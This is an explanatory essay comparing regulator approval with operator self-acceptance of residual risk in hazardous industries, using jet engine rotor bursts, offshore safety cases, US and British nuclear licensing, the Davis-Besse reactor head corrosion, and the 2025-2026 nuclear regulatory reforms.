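# Regulator approval and operator self-acceptance of residual risk

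## Residual risk and who may accept it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen safety measures are in place. No hazardous industry eliminates it, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk may be taken. This decision is called risk acceptance, and someone answerable for the risk should make it. Countries have assigned the decision in two broad ways. Under regulator approval, an official body must find a design or an activity safe enough before operation begins. Under self-acceptance, the organisation that creates or runs the risk decides, while a regulator sets goals and questions the reasoning. Airliners and nuclear power stations need approval, while most ordinary workplaces operate under self-acceptance. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also largely accepted their own risks, and governments now disagree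 about whether that should continue.

Jet engines show why someone has to decide how much residual risk to accept. The discs inside a turbine engine spin so fast that, when one breaks, the pieces can tear through the casing and into a wing, a fuel tank or the cabin. There were 676 such bursts in the 28 years to 1989, against roughly 1,090 million hours of airline engine running, or about one for every 1.6 million hours. In 93 cases the aeroplane took significant damage but could still land safely. Another 15 ended in a crash landing, critical injuries, deaths or the loss of the aircraft. These figures come from EASA's *AMC 20-128A Design Considerations for Minimizing Hazards Caused by Uncontained Turbine Engine* (2003), guidance to manufacturers from the European Union's aviation regulator. The causes included swallowed birds, corrosion and inspection errors, and failure analysis would not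 have predicted many of them.

EASA therefore tells designers to assume that a disc will burst. They move critical parts out of the likely path of debris, duplicate and separate the parts that cannot move, and shield what they can. Then they calculate the remaining risk. The guideline is no more than a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe when a third of a disc breaks loose, averaged over every rotor on the aeroplane, and 1 in 40 for a smaller piece. Because the calculation assumes a burst, it does not account for how often discs burst. EASA describes the ratios as design goals, accepts that some aeroplanes may not reach them, and says it drew them from evaluations of large aeroplanes that already had practical protection. The ratios are thus based on what competent designers had achieved, not on what passengers would accept. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concedes in a policy statement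 that most airplane designs leave some fragment paths for which nobody can guarantee safe flight and landing.

Who may accept the residual risk and allow the engine to run? The manufacturer's engineers did the calculations, and the regulator wrote the guideline. The airline will fly the aeroplane, and the passengers will sit beside the engine without being consulted.

### Four acts behind the word "approval"

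"Approval" covers four separate acts: setting the criterion, such as 1 in 20; judging whether the evidence meets it; accepting the risk that remains; and answering for any harm that results. One body may perform all four, or a different body may perform each. Arguments about regulation often go wrong because one speaker means judging the evidence and the other means accepting the risk.

Guidance differs on whether approving a system means accepting its residual risk. The University of York's *Risk acceptance*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems, treats approval as requiring the approving bodies to accept the residual risk themselves. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes nearly the opposite position on offshore oil platforms. There the duty holder, the organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk, must write a safety case, which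 is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. HSE then accepts or refuses the case. According to HSE's guidance for inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, acceptance means that the document makes a reasoned case for health and safety, but "does not mean that the installation is safe".

Safety case acceptance, a regulator's finding that a safety case is adequate, differs from risk acceptance, which stays with the operator. HSE's criteria support this distinction. The case must contain the facts that the regulations demand. It must show no evident breach of safety law on major accident hazards, or include a plan to correct the breach. Its demonstrations must not be deficient, though "demonstrate" here means show rather than prove, and HSE wants its inspectors to use professional judgement instead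 of extensive scrutiny. They assess the document and any clarifications without verifying it. Running a platform without an accepted case is still an offence, so operators need HSE's acceptance even though HSE declines to vouch for the case's contents.

The distinction is less clear in practice than on paper. One of HSE's grounds for calling a demonstration deficient is that further measures to reduce the risk are reasonably practicable. An inspector who applies that test must judge whether the residual risk should be reduced further, which is close to judging the risk itself.

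Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, runs a similar system. Its publication *The safety case in context* (2022) states that the "operator owns the safety case". Under the *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025), NOPSEMA's assessors generally assume that the operator's information is correct. They check the whole case in general terms and always examine some legal requirements closely. For a new case, they also study at least three topics in detail, two of them specific major accidents where possible. They have 90 days to notify the operator of a decision, and should prefer refusing a case to accepting it with conditions. Yet *Offshore petroleum safety case approvals* (2023), NOPSEMA's short guide to the same process, says the regulator decides whether to "approve or reject" a case. A reader could fairly conclude that the Australian government had approved the platform's risk.

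### How low is low enough

Two further terms, "goal-setting" and "prescriptive", describe how a government states its criterion. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (2001), by Penny, Eaton and two other engineers from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and the safety consultancy Adelard, explains them with the example of a cliff. A goal-setting regime requires the duty holder to keep people from falling over the edge but lets it choose how, while a prescriptive regime requires a one-metre rail.

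The most common goal in British and Australian safety law is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". A duty holder must keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reductions would grossly exceed their benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the duty holder stop as soon as the cost exceeded the benefit. The word "grossly" goes back to a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), Lord Mance called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, as the trade magazine SHP reported. Under NOPSEMA's plain-language version, which omits the word, operators stop when cost or difficulty outweighs the benefit.

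ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") does not set a fixed level of risk. An old plant and a new one can both meet it with different chances of killing someone, because improvements cost more on the old one. That makes it a poor guide for anyone who wants to know how much danger they are in, and it leaves a great deal to the judgment of whoever weighs the cost of an improvement against the reduction in risk.

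### Five arrangements

Arrangements range from heavy involvement by the regulator to almost none before an accident. At one end, the regulator approves a design, as it does for aeroplanes. A licence or permission to operate is the next step along the range. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* (2021) describes a licence as authorising work that would otherwise be unlawful, such as stripping asbestos or making explosives. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence. It can also impose hold points, which are stages the licensee may not pass without ONR's permission. Safety case acceptance is in the middle of the range.

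Notification with a power to object is the next level down. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes one version. The licensee submits its safety case for a proposed activity, and ONR replies either that it intends no formal action, in which case the licensee can go ahead, or that it will assess the proposal, in which case work should not start until ONR is content. The licensee grants ONR this power in its own site procedures, and it has no basis in statute. If the licensee ignores the result, ONR must consider using its legal powers. ONR notes that inspectors rarely use notifications and that formal agreements are much more common.

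At the self-acceptance extreme, nobody outside the firm reviews the risk beforehand. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places a general duty on employers, and the courts enforce it after something has gone wrong. Deka Chambers' *The Obviousness of Risk* (2021) describes a hotel guest who fell to his death from a window whose sill was 46 centimetres above the floor. The hotel had never assessed the window, so it had accepted the risk without noticing it. It pleaded guilty to criminal offences, and someone later fitted a restrictor that cost £7 to £8. The hotel should have bought one under any reading of ALARP.

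| Arrangement | Sets the criterion | Judges the evidence | Accepts the risk | Answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a design | Regulator | Regulator, using the manufacturer's analysis | Regulator, in effect | Manufacturer in law; regulator in public |
| Licence or permission to operate | Legislature and regulator | Licensee's committees, then regulator | Licensee first, then regulator by permitting | Licensee in law; regulator in public |
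| Acceptance of a safety case | Law sets a goal; operator turns it into standards | Operator; regulator tests the argument | Operator | Operator |
| Notification with a power to object | Law and licence conditions | Operator; regulator if it chooses | Operator, unless the regulator steps in | Operator |
| General duty | Legislature in broad words; courts fill them in | Operator before; court after | Operator | Operator |

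The last column of the table barely changes because the firm is legally responsible under every arrangement. The arrangements differ in who accepts the risk. Under design approval, the body that in effect accepts the risk faces political consequences but does not pay for the harm.

In practice, regulators mix these arrangements. When Penny and colleagues wrote, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority used both for the same kind of equipment, depending largely on the organisation's size. Large air traffic organisations, such as National Air Traffic Services, produced and approved their own safety cases under procedures that the Authority had approved, and the Authority audited them. Smaller organisations typically sent their cases to the Authority for approval.

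### The argument for approval

The case for making a regulator decide rests on who gains and who gets hurt. It runs as follows.

1. After every reasonable measure some risk remains, and operation exposes people to it.
2. Many of those people gain little from the activity, while the operator takes the profit.
3. An operator that takes the gain and bears only part of the loss will accept more risk than it would if it bore the whole loss.
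4. Penalties after an accident do not close the gap, because the worst accidents cost more than a company can pay.
5. So a body with no share in the profit should make the finding before operation begins.

In a made-up example, an operator gains 10 from running a plant. The expected loss from accidents is 30, of which the operator would bear a fifth, or 6. An operator that is honest and calculates correctly will still run the plant, because it comes out 4 ahead, even though everyone taken together is 20 worse off.

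Bias can also enter the calculation itself. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, a seminar paper by an Australian government official that draws mostly on British experience, describes a gas platform whose main export pipeline ran beside the living quarters. In a numerical assessment, the risks came out too low to warrant changes. Good engineering practice nevertheless called for them, and the platform got stronger blast walls, an automatic blowdown system and firmer pipe supports. This is one case, and Wilkinson attributes much of the problem to using such methods beyond what the failure data support. But sparse data also leave room for an operator to reach the result it prefers.

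The fourth premise explains why support for prior control is strongest where the worst possible accident is largest. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review for the British business department, reports that some scholars think prescriptive rules will always be a necessary backstop where conduct could cause widespread catastrophe, such as a nuclear accident. HSE (2025) also warns, in internal guidance on ALARP decisions, that its major-hazards directorate will put public trust at risk unless it properly ensures that duty holders have taken all necessary measures.

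The conclusion depends on the regulator being able to judge better than the biased operator, which the premises do not establish. Regulators may lack the knowledge, and many then delegate checking or approval work to others, often the regulated firm's own staff. This becomes over-delegation when the regulator can no longer judge the findings made in its name. A regulator may also come to share the operator's bias through regulatory capture, in which the industry's influence shifts regulation away from the public interest.

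It would count against the argument for prior approval if comparable activities proved equally safe without it, or if regulators approved nearly everything or changed little in what they approved. It would also count against the argument if accidents clustered in matters that the regulator had cleared by relying on the applicant's own analysis, which would suggest that the regulator had not made an independent judgment.

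### The argument for self-acceptance

Those who would leave the decision with the operator argue first that whoever creates a risk must control it, a principle that British law took from the Robens report of 1972. They also rely on the operator's greater knowledge. Wilkinson points out that a regulator can never be on site all the time, does not run the plant, and will always know it less well than the people who do. Penny and colleagues extend this argument to new technology. They argue that rules are based on past experience, so in a fast-changing field rules can require the wrong thing or even block current best practice, and that the innovator is better placed than the regulator to make a new design safe.

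The remaining premise reverses the case for approval, because when an outsider decides, the operator stops deciding. Penny and colleagues observe that a firm under prescriptive rules can meet its legal responsibilities just by carrying out the listed actions. If an accident follows anyway, people blame the rules and those who wrote them, and safety comes to look like the regulator's job. Decker cites the 1979 US presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which concluded that the regulatory system had created "rule-following automatons". On this view, the operator should accept the risk in its own name and the regulator should confine itself to challenge, which means questioning the operator's safety reasoning, with or without a power to stop the activity.

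Much of this evidence concerns prescriptive rules, though, and a government can decide how to state the criterion separately from who accepts the risk. A regulator can approve a design against a broad goal, and EASA's rotor guidance comes close to this, since manufacturers may use other methods and may miss the ratios for good reason. A firm can also accept its own risk under a detailed rulebook. Evidence that box-ticking dulls an operator's attention therefore does not show that prior approval does. Prior approval may plausibly have the same effect, but that would need separate evidence.

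The knowledge premise is also incomplete. Knowing most about a plant does not make anyone willing to act on that knowledge, and the premise leaves out the incentives in the arithmetic above. Wilkinson more or less grants this, since the paper's safety case regime depends on a competent, independent regulator with the power to prohibit the activity. Wilkinson also concedes that a regulator that has accepted a safety case may appear to have failed when a major accident happens. If so, moving from approval to acceptance of a safety case does not restore undivided responsibility to the operator. Decker reports that some scholars argue policy makers like goals, in areas such as financial services, because goals pass the potential blame for failure to the firms.

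The case for self-acceptance would be weaker if operators' own assessments erred mostly toward continuing to operate, or if inquiries kept finding that a firm had the warning in its files and operated anyway. It would also be weaker if firms bought their safety reasoning from outside, since the case for trusting them rests on what they know. Decker found something like this among smaller firms in some goal-based systems, where a "compliance industry" of consultants had grown up. Decker also reports that little empirical work has systematically compared goals and rules, and Wilkinson notes that major accidents are so rare that a definitive verdict could take a long time.

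### How courts judge acceptance afterwards

Under a general duty, no one tests the operator's acceptance of residual risk until someone is hurt, and then a court has to reconstruct what was reasonable beforehand. In *Risk-based Regulation in the UK*, Ball-King (2020) examined a series of British cases and found that courts do this in different ways. Ball-King attributes the variation partly to different understandings of "risk", disagreement over when residual risk is acceptable, and doubt about whether past data can measure risk at all.

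Case law leaves the meaning of "risk" imprecise. In the Science Museum case of 1993, which concerned possible public exposure to *Legionella* bacteria from cooling towers, Lord Justice Steyn gave the word its ordinary meaning, a situation involving exposure to danger. Pump Court, in a legal commentary, finds it surprising that there is so little other authority. In 2008 the Court of Appeal considered the prosecution of James Porter, headmaster of a school in North Wales, and held that a risk must be real and not fanciful. It added that no objective test could draw the line in every case, as the New Law Journal's *Tort* (2008) records. Ball-King cites two cases with very different outcomes, although their facts also differed. The operator of Warwick Castle was fined £350,000 after a death in its moat, while the other case found no duty to put railings along a heritage quayside.

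An accident-free record gives operators limited protection. Harrington and Forlin (2008), in *Child's play*, note that after *Porter* a previous similar accident can be relevant to whether a risk was real, but the absence of one proves little at a single site. Aircraft engineers needed about a billion engine hours to record 15 severe rotor bursts, and no school or hotel will ever have that much data. Compliance with rules is not a full defence either. In *ZZZ v Ministry of Defence*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, the experts agreed that refurbishment works had not triggered the Building Regulations. The trial judge still found a low balustrade inherently unsafe and the pre-accident risk assessment inadequate, according to Exchange Chambers' *The duty does not flicker on and off* (2026).

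The courts have tried to keep hindsight out of decisions about guilt. Pump Court reads two leading cases, *Chargot* and *Tangerine*, as confirming that the law concerns foresight. The prosecution must show a real and foreseeable risk, but not that the defendant could have predicted the precise accident, or even that the breach caused it. Ball-King sees a greater danger of hindsight at sentencing, when a judge has to estimate how likely harm was before the event while knowing that it happened. Ball-King cites an appeal by Tata Steel in which the court cut the company's fine by a quarter after revising that estimate.

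Ball-King argues for closer attention to the details of the British model, which still has wide support, rather than for abandoning it. But the variation weakens one reply to the argument for approval. Self-acceptance without prior control relies on the prospect of a court case to make operators take account of losses that would otherwise fall on other people. A firm that cannot tell in advance what a court will consider acceptable may spend too much on trivial hazards and still overlook the £8 window restrictor.

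## Nuclear licensing in the United States and Britain

American and British reactors can fail in the same ways, but the two countries give different parties responsibility for accepting the residual risk. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a five-member body with a large technical staff, must find a plant safe enough before it runs. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses the site and can withhold permission at chosen stages, while the licensee makes the case that the plant is safe and is responsible for that case. The difference is clearer when the owner of a running plant asks to make it slightly more dangerous than when a new plant is proposed, because both regulators study new plants for years, whereas a change to a running plant requires someone to agree to a specific amount of added risk.

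### Adequate protection

The Atomic Energy Act, the US statute on civil nuclear power, forbids anyone to run a power reactor without a licence. Before granting one, NRC must find "reasonable assurance" of "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Neither phrase has a numerical definition. Reasonable assurance means well-supported confidence, short of proof. NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), describes adequate protection as the level that NRC must reasonably assure "regardless of economic cost". NRC also equates it with the absence of undue risk, and reserves the power to require action beyond its existing rules.

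In *Union of Concerned Scientists v NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may when it orders anything more. The backfit rule, section 50.109 of NRC's regulations, applies this to plants that already hold a licence. Before NRC orders an upgrade, it must show that the upgrade would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the cost. It does not have to show this if the plant does not meet an existing requirement or if the upgrade is needed for adequate protection.

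An applicant for an American licence therefore has to persuade NRC that the plant is safe enough, but once the licence is granted, NRC has to show that an improvement is worth making. In Britain, ALARP requires the licensee to keep looking for improvements for the life of the plant. Owners invest on the basis of a licence, and the American rule protects them from a regulator that keeps changing its requirements. The rule also lets them leave out improvements that are worth making but fall short of "substantial".

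### An extra five in a million

A licence fixes the plant's design and operating limits, and the owner needs an amendment for any significant change. Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers requests that would raise the risk. Its main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that the fuel overheats enough to be damaged. Engineers calculate this with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power, and trace what follows if each safety system works or fails. They then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in damaged fuel.

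NRC's staff treat a request according to the size of the increase:

| Added core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it without requiring a calculated total, though signs of a total well above 100 in a million shift attention to reducing risk |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 100 in a million |
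| Above 10 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

These limits come from the Commission's 1986 safety goals, which set the acceptable risk from nuclear plants at 0.1 per cent of the other risks the public faces.

Suppose an owner wants to retire an old backup pump that is expensive to maintain. The owner calculates that the plant's core damage frequency is 40 in a million per year with the pump and would be 45 without it. The staff will consider the request because the increase of 5 falls in the middle band and the total stays under 100. They would not consider it at a plant that started from 98, because the total would rise to 103. An extra 5 in a million per year means one more core damage accident for every 200,000 years of running. If this plant has 30 years left, the change adds a chance of about 1 in 6,700 over its remaining life. If a hundred plants made the same change, there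 would be one more accident among them every 2,000 years.

The request must also meet limits on large early releases, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away. These limits are ten times lower than those for core damage. If a tenth of the added accidents led to such a release, the increase would be 0.5 in a million, again in the middle band. If three-tenths did, the increase would be 1.5 in a million, and NRC would not normally consider the request, even though the core damage figure would be unchanged.

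Favourable risk estimates do not guarantee approval. The change must also comply with the regulations or come with a request for an exemption, preserve defence in depth (several layers of protection that do not all fail together), and keep sufficient safety margins. The owner must monitor the results. NRC explains in the guide that it could in theory have let owners drop every costly measure that adequate protection does not require. It decided against this because of uncertainty and because safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry, so reactors should run at "a prudent margin above adequate protection".

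If the staff grant the amendment, NRC has accepted the extra five in a million. It set the criterion, judged the evidence and made the decision, and it calls the bands "risk acceptance guidelines". But the evidence is the owner's own model, and NRC warns that such a model may have the wrong failure rates or the wrong physics, or may leave something out. It therefore keeps the lines between the bands "intentionally blurry" so that staff can use their judgement. Owners don't have this latitude where NRC lets them approve their own changes. If a figure is over the line, the owner has to bring the request to NRC.

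### The same pump in Britain

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company needs a site licence to build or run a power reactor. Most of the licence's standard conditions require the licensee to make "adequate arrangements" for some part of safety, and the licensee works out what those are. Under Condition 22, which covers modifications, the licensee grades each proposed change by the harm it could do if badly conceived or carried out. For a serious change, the licensee writes a safety case, has staff independent of the project check it, and takes it to its nuclear safety committee. ONR can also set a hold point for such a change. The licensee decides on most minor changes alone.

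The licensee owns the safety case throughout, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examine samples of it. They use ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which set pairs of numerical targets. For accidents that would give someone off the site a dose above one sievert, enough to cause radiation sickness, the upper target is 1 in 10,000 per year and the lower is 1 in a million. ONR expects improvement if the risk is above the upper target. If it is below the lower one, inspectors need not seek further reductions, although the licensee still has a legal duty to reduce risk.

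Neither target would settle the question of the pump, because the licensee must also ask whether it could reasonably do more to reduce the risk. It starts with good practice at comparable plants and considers cost where good practice gives no answer. In a made-up example, a core damage accident would cost £50 billion, so an added risk of 5 in a million per year has an expected cost of £250,000 a year. Keeping the old pump costs £2 million a year. A portable pump on a trailer would cost £300,000 a year and reduce the added risk by 4 in a million, a benefit of £200,000 a year.

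Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the licensee could retire the old pump and buy nothing. Under ALARP it should buy the portable pump, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. With the portable pump in place, keeping the old one as well would avert only another 1 in a million of risk, worth £50,000, at 40 times that cost. The licensee can therefore retire the old pump, and the added risk is 1 in a million instead of 5 in a million. NRC could approve the full 5 in a million if the request met its other principles, because its bands do not depend on whether a cheap substitute exists.

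The British test can also be more permissive. If there were no affordable substitute, a licensee could argue for a larger increase in risk than NRC would normally consider, since ALARP sets no ceiling for a single change. The result also depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. If the assumed cost of the accident were halved, the portable pump would cost three times its benefit, a much more arguable case.

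Formally, the licensee accepts the residual risk. But if ONR has set a hold point, ONR must also consent, and a licensee whose project is waiting for that consent may not feel that it is making the decision.

### Davis-Besse

The pump case is simple because the owner knows what it is asking for. NRC faced a more complicated case in 2001 at Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio. That August, NRC had issued a bulletin about cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid, or head, of a reactor vessel. A crack running all the way round a nozzle could let it shoot out and drain cooling water from the reactor.

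According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear campaign group, inspections had already found such cracks at every other American plant like Davis-Besse. NRC staff prepared an order to shut the reactor for inspection by 31 December 2001. FirstEnergy resisted, saying the reactor could run safely until its refuelling outage at the end of March. The two sides compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February, and NRC shelved the order.

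The staff had reason to expect leaks. According to NIRS, a FirstEnergy vice president conceded to NRC on 8 November that there was "a high likelihood" of them. NIRS also quotes an NRC status report of 30 November, in which the staff wrote that continued operation could take the risk "above the normally accepted guidelines of RG 1.174" but would not pose an undue risk to the public. If the quotation is fair, the staff saw that the plant might exceed their numerical guideline and relied instead on the vaguer legal standard that underlies it. NIRS chose its quotations to make a case, however, and in a letter to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, NRC (2004) denied that its risk estimate had exceeded accepted levels.

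Hubert Bell, NRC's Inspector General, reported on the decision on 30 December 2002. According to the construction magazine ENR's summary, he found that the staff had let FirstEnergy delay the inspections by about six weeks, largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost the company. The Commission's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for all five members in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that one of Bell's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". In the rebuttal released with NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003), the Commission maintained that the agreed February date had made an order unnecessary.

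Both sides accept that the staff were preparing an order and dropped it. They disagree about why, and the legal standard does little to settle that. NRC was entitled to consider FirstEnergy's losses if adequate protection was not in doubt, but should have ignored them if it was. The term "adequate protection" was too vague to determine which case applied to the plant.

When FirstEnergy finally inspected the head, it found that boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had leaked through three cracked tubes and eaten a hole in the steel. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the hole was four inches by five and six inches deep, and that only 6.35 millimetres of stainless steel lining, which had held, remained where there should also have been 165 millimetres of carbon steel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the damage the most serious safety issue at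 an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island in 1979.

The six-week delay did not cause the hole. An NRC inspection team concluded that evidence of the corrosion went back at least to 1998 and that FirstEnergy had missed several chances to find it. Shutting down in December would still have uncovered the damage six weeks sooner, which mattered because a quarter of an inch of steel was holding back the reactor's coolant. The operator was primarily responsible for the longer failure, since it had not properly removed boric acid deposits from the head, but NRC was responsible too. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, recorded that NRC's own managers conceded that its work during the plant's refuelling in April 2000 showed "an institutional failure". GAO added that weaknesses it and NRC had identified before the incident persisted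 in 2004.

Davis-Besse is a problem for both models. FirstEnergy knew the plant best and had the evidence on top of its own reactor, but that knowledge did not protect anyone. The NRC had the power to stop the plant and had drafted an order to do so, but it still negotiated. In autumn 2001 both argued about cracked nozzles, and neither took account of the worst danger, which was a hole.

### The complaint that approval costs too much

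Davis-Besse suggests that the US regulator was too reluctant to refuse an operator. Since 2025, the US and British governments have acted on the opposite complaint, that regulators take too long to grant approval.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the order requires the NRC to revise its regulations to balance safety against nuclear energy's benefits to the economy and national security. The NRC must also set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, including 18 months for an application to build and operate a reactor. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives a deadline of nine months for the proposed rules and 18 months, or 23 November 2026, for the final ones.

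In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to meet the executive order's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By 1 September the schedule had slipped, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave expected final dates of 17 February 2027 for the radiation protection rule and 26 February 2027 for the main reactor licensing rule, both well past the deadline.

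NRC has completed some of the smaller changes under the order. In October 2026 it adopted a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use test data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War. According to NRC's announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), this was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants must still show that they comply with NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

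In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts that Congress created to advise on reactor hazards. The panel will concentrate on new kinds of design and other safety-significant questions. The NRC listed the measure among its rulemakings as "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". The panel's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

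The main proposal, which NRC issued in July, runs to 553 pages and has 17 parts. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates savings of $1.86 billion for NRC and the industry, or $802 million once future savings are discounted at 7 per cent a year. Much of the proposal concerns paperwork and how long licences last, but a few provisions would move risk acceptance from NRC towards the owner.

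One of them concerns changes like retiring the pump. Owners can already make a change without asking NRC if it does not cause a "more than minimal" increase in the frequency of accidents or equipment failures. Under the proposal, they could show this with core damage and large release figures from a model that NRC had accepted in an earlier application. NRC leaves the detail to draft guidance, but argues that a "very small" increase could reasonably go without review. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, "very small" means below 1 in a million. If NRC keeps that meaning, the owner would still have to ask before adding 5 in a million, but could make many smaller changes based on its own calculations.

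An owner that wants to replace an analytical method described in its safety report often needs NRC's approval, even when the new method is more accurate. Under another proposed provision, NRC would approve the owner's programme for testing its models, and the owner could then change methods within that programme by itself. This delegation makes sense where NRC's reviews mostly delay better tools, but NRC would see fewer of the models behind the numbers it relies on.

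Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the NRC could also no longer order changes to a certified design merely to make plants more alike. It also describes a separate proposal to remove ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", from the radiation rules. ALARA is an American principle similar to ALARP that applies to radiation doses, and NRC officials argue that it has led to open-ended, subjective demands at very low doses. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) confirms that the numerical dose limits would remain. Licensees would then have a clearer idea of when they had done enough, and less reason to go further.

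The British complaint is stranger because British licensees are already supposed to be making the decision. In early 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, commissioned a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, an economist who used to run the Office of Fair Trading. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, was published that November with 47 recommendations. In the passages quoted by World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*, the Taskforce blamed a complex and risk-averse system for much of the industry's relative decline and called for a "radical reset". It also blamed regulators, government and industry together, so its diagnosis does not show how much of any overrun came from ONR's decisions.

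The prime minister accepted all the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, and the government published guidance on applying ALARP, with nine principles, according to *Unlocking the future* by the law firm Burges Salmon. In March 2026 the energy minister told Parliament that the government agreed the system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious", and promised to maintain high safety standards (Shanks, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*). Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that nuclear projects were to have one lead regulator immediately. The remaining reforms should follow by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. In its response to the Taskforce, ONR (2025) said it was ready to remove unnecessary burdens while keeping rigorous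 standards.

### As low as the regulator will permit

The British regime leaves the decision with the licensee, yet it still produces complaints about slow approval. One possible reason is that licensees no longer decide for themselves when the risk is low enough, although they still sign the safety case. In June 2026 the Hazards Forum, a British body for people who work on major industrial hazards, brought together about 30 senior practitioners from hazardous industries and their regulators. Its account of the meeting, *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, reports that people increasingly understand ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) to mean as low as the regulator will permit.

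The incentives make this plausible. Suppose an inspector asks for a measure that costs £3 million and averts £100,000 of expected harm. The law would not require it, because the cost is 30 times the benefit. But if arguing the point delays a restart by a week, and each day of lost output costs £500,000, the argument costs £3.5 million. That is more than the measure itself, so the licensee pays for it without objecting. The participants described similar incentives, saying that the operator alone bears the consequences of a wrong decision and that an operator who asks for clarity is sometimes told that only a court can settle the point.

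The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's interim report (2025) also found that the way both sides interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge. This corroboration is weaker than it looks, because the participants in the Forum's meeting already knew the Taskforce's diagnosis. The Forum had called the meeting to find out whether the diagnosis applied to other industries. Some participants also work for companies that would gain from a lighter regime, although nobody at the meeting argued for less regulation.

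Nobody seems to have collected figures on this, such as how often ONR asks for a measure that the licensee considers grossly disproportionate, how often the licensee objects, and who wins. Without such figures, the claim is a plausible report from people in a position to know. It is most plausible at hold points, where waiting costs money, and least so for the minor changes that licensees approve themselves.

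The phrase can also describe two different failures. The Forum mostly means over-compliance, where licensees spend money on measures that barely reduce risk. A licensee that stops once the inspector is satisfied may also do too little, because it no longer looks for hazards the inspector has not raised. That would be the worse outcome, and complaints about cost would not reveal it. The Forum comes close to this point when it says that offshore safety cases now run to 400 to 800 pages and that few of the workers they protect will ever read them. It suggests that a day on site with an experienced inspector might reveal more than the document does.

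### Those who fear weaker review

Some of the warnings about reform come from people who want more reactors. In a report on the American changes, the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a Washington research group, was sympathetic to a faster and more consistent NRC but cautioned that the changes must not damage confidence in independent oversight.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, supports efficiency too. But in its comment on the July proposal, which McGuire posted, it insists that guardrails must remain to achieve adequate protection. Supporters of nuclear power have good reason to worry, because an accident at one plant would hurt the whole industry. Japan's regulator lost public trust after Fukushima partly because it had been too close to the companies it oversaw.

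NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the July proposal strips out "unnecessary conservatism". The best technical reply is NRC's own argument from 2018, when it justified its margin above adequate protection by pointing to problems that nobody had yet found. Such a margin looks unnecessary until one of those problems turns up, as the hole at Davis-Besse did. An owner cannot use a risk model to tell which margins are safe to remove if the model leaves out the danger.

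If a reviewer reaches a fixed deadline with a question unresolved, they must either refuse the application or approve it with the question open, and an agency under orders to speed up will feel pressure to approve. The strength of that pressure depends largely on whether NRC may pause the deadline when an applicant's evidence is poor.

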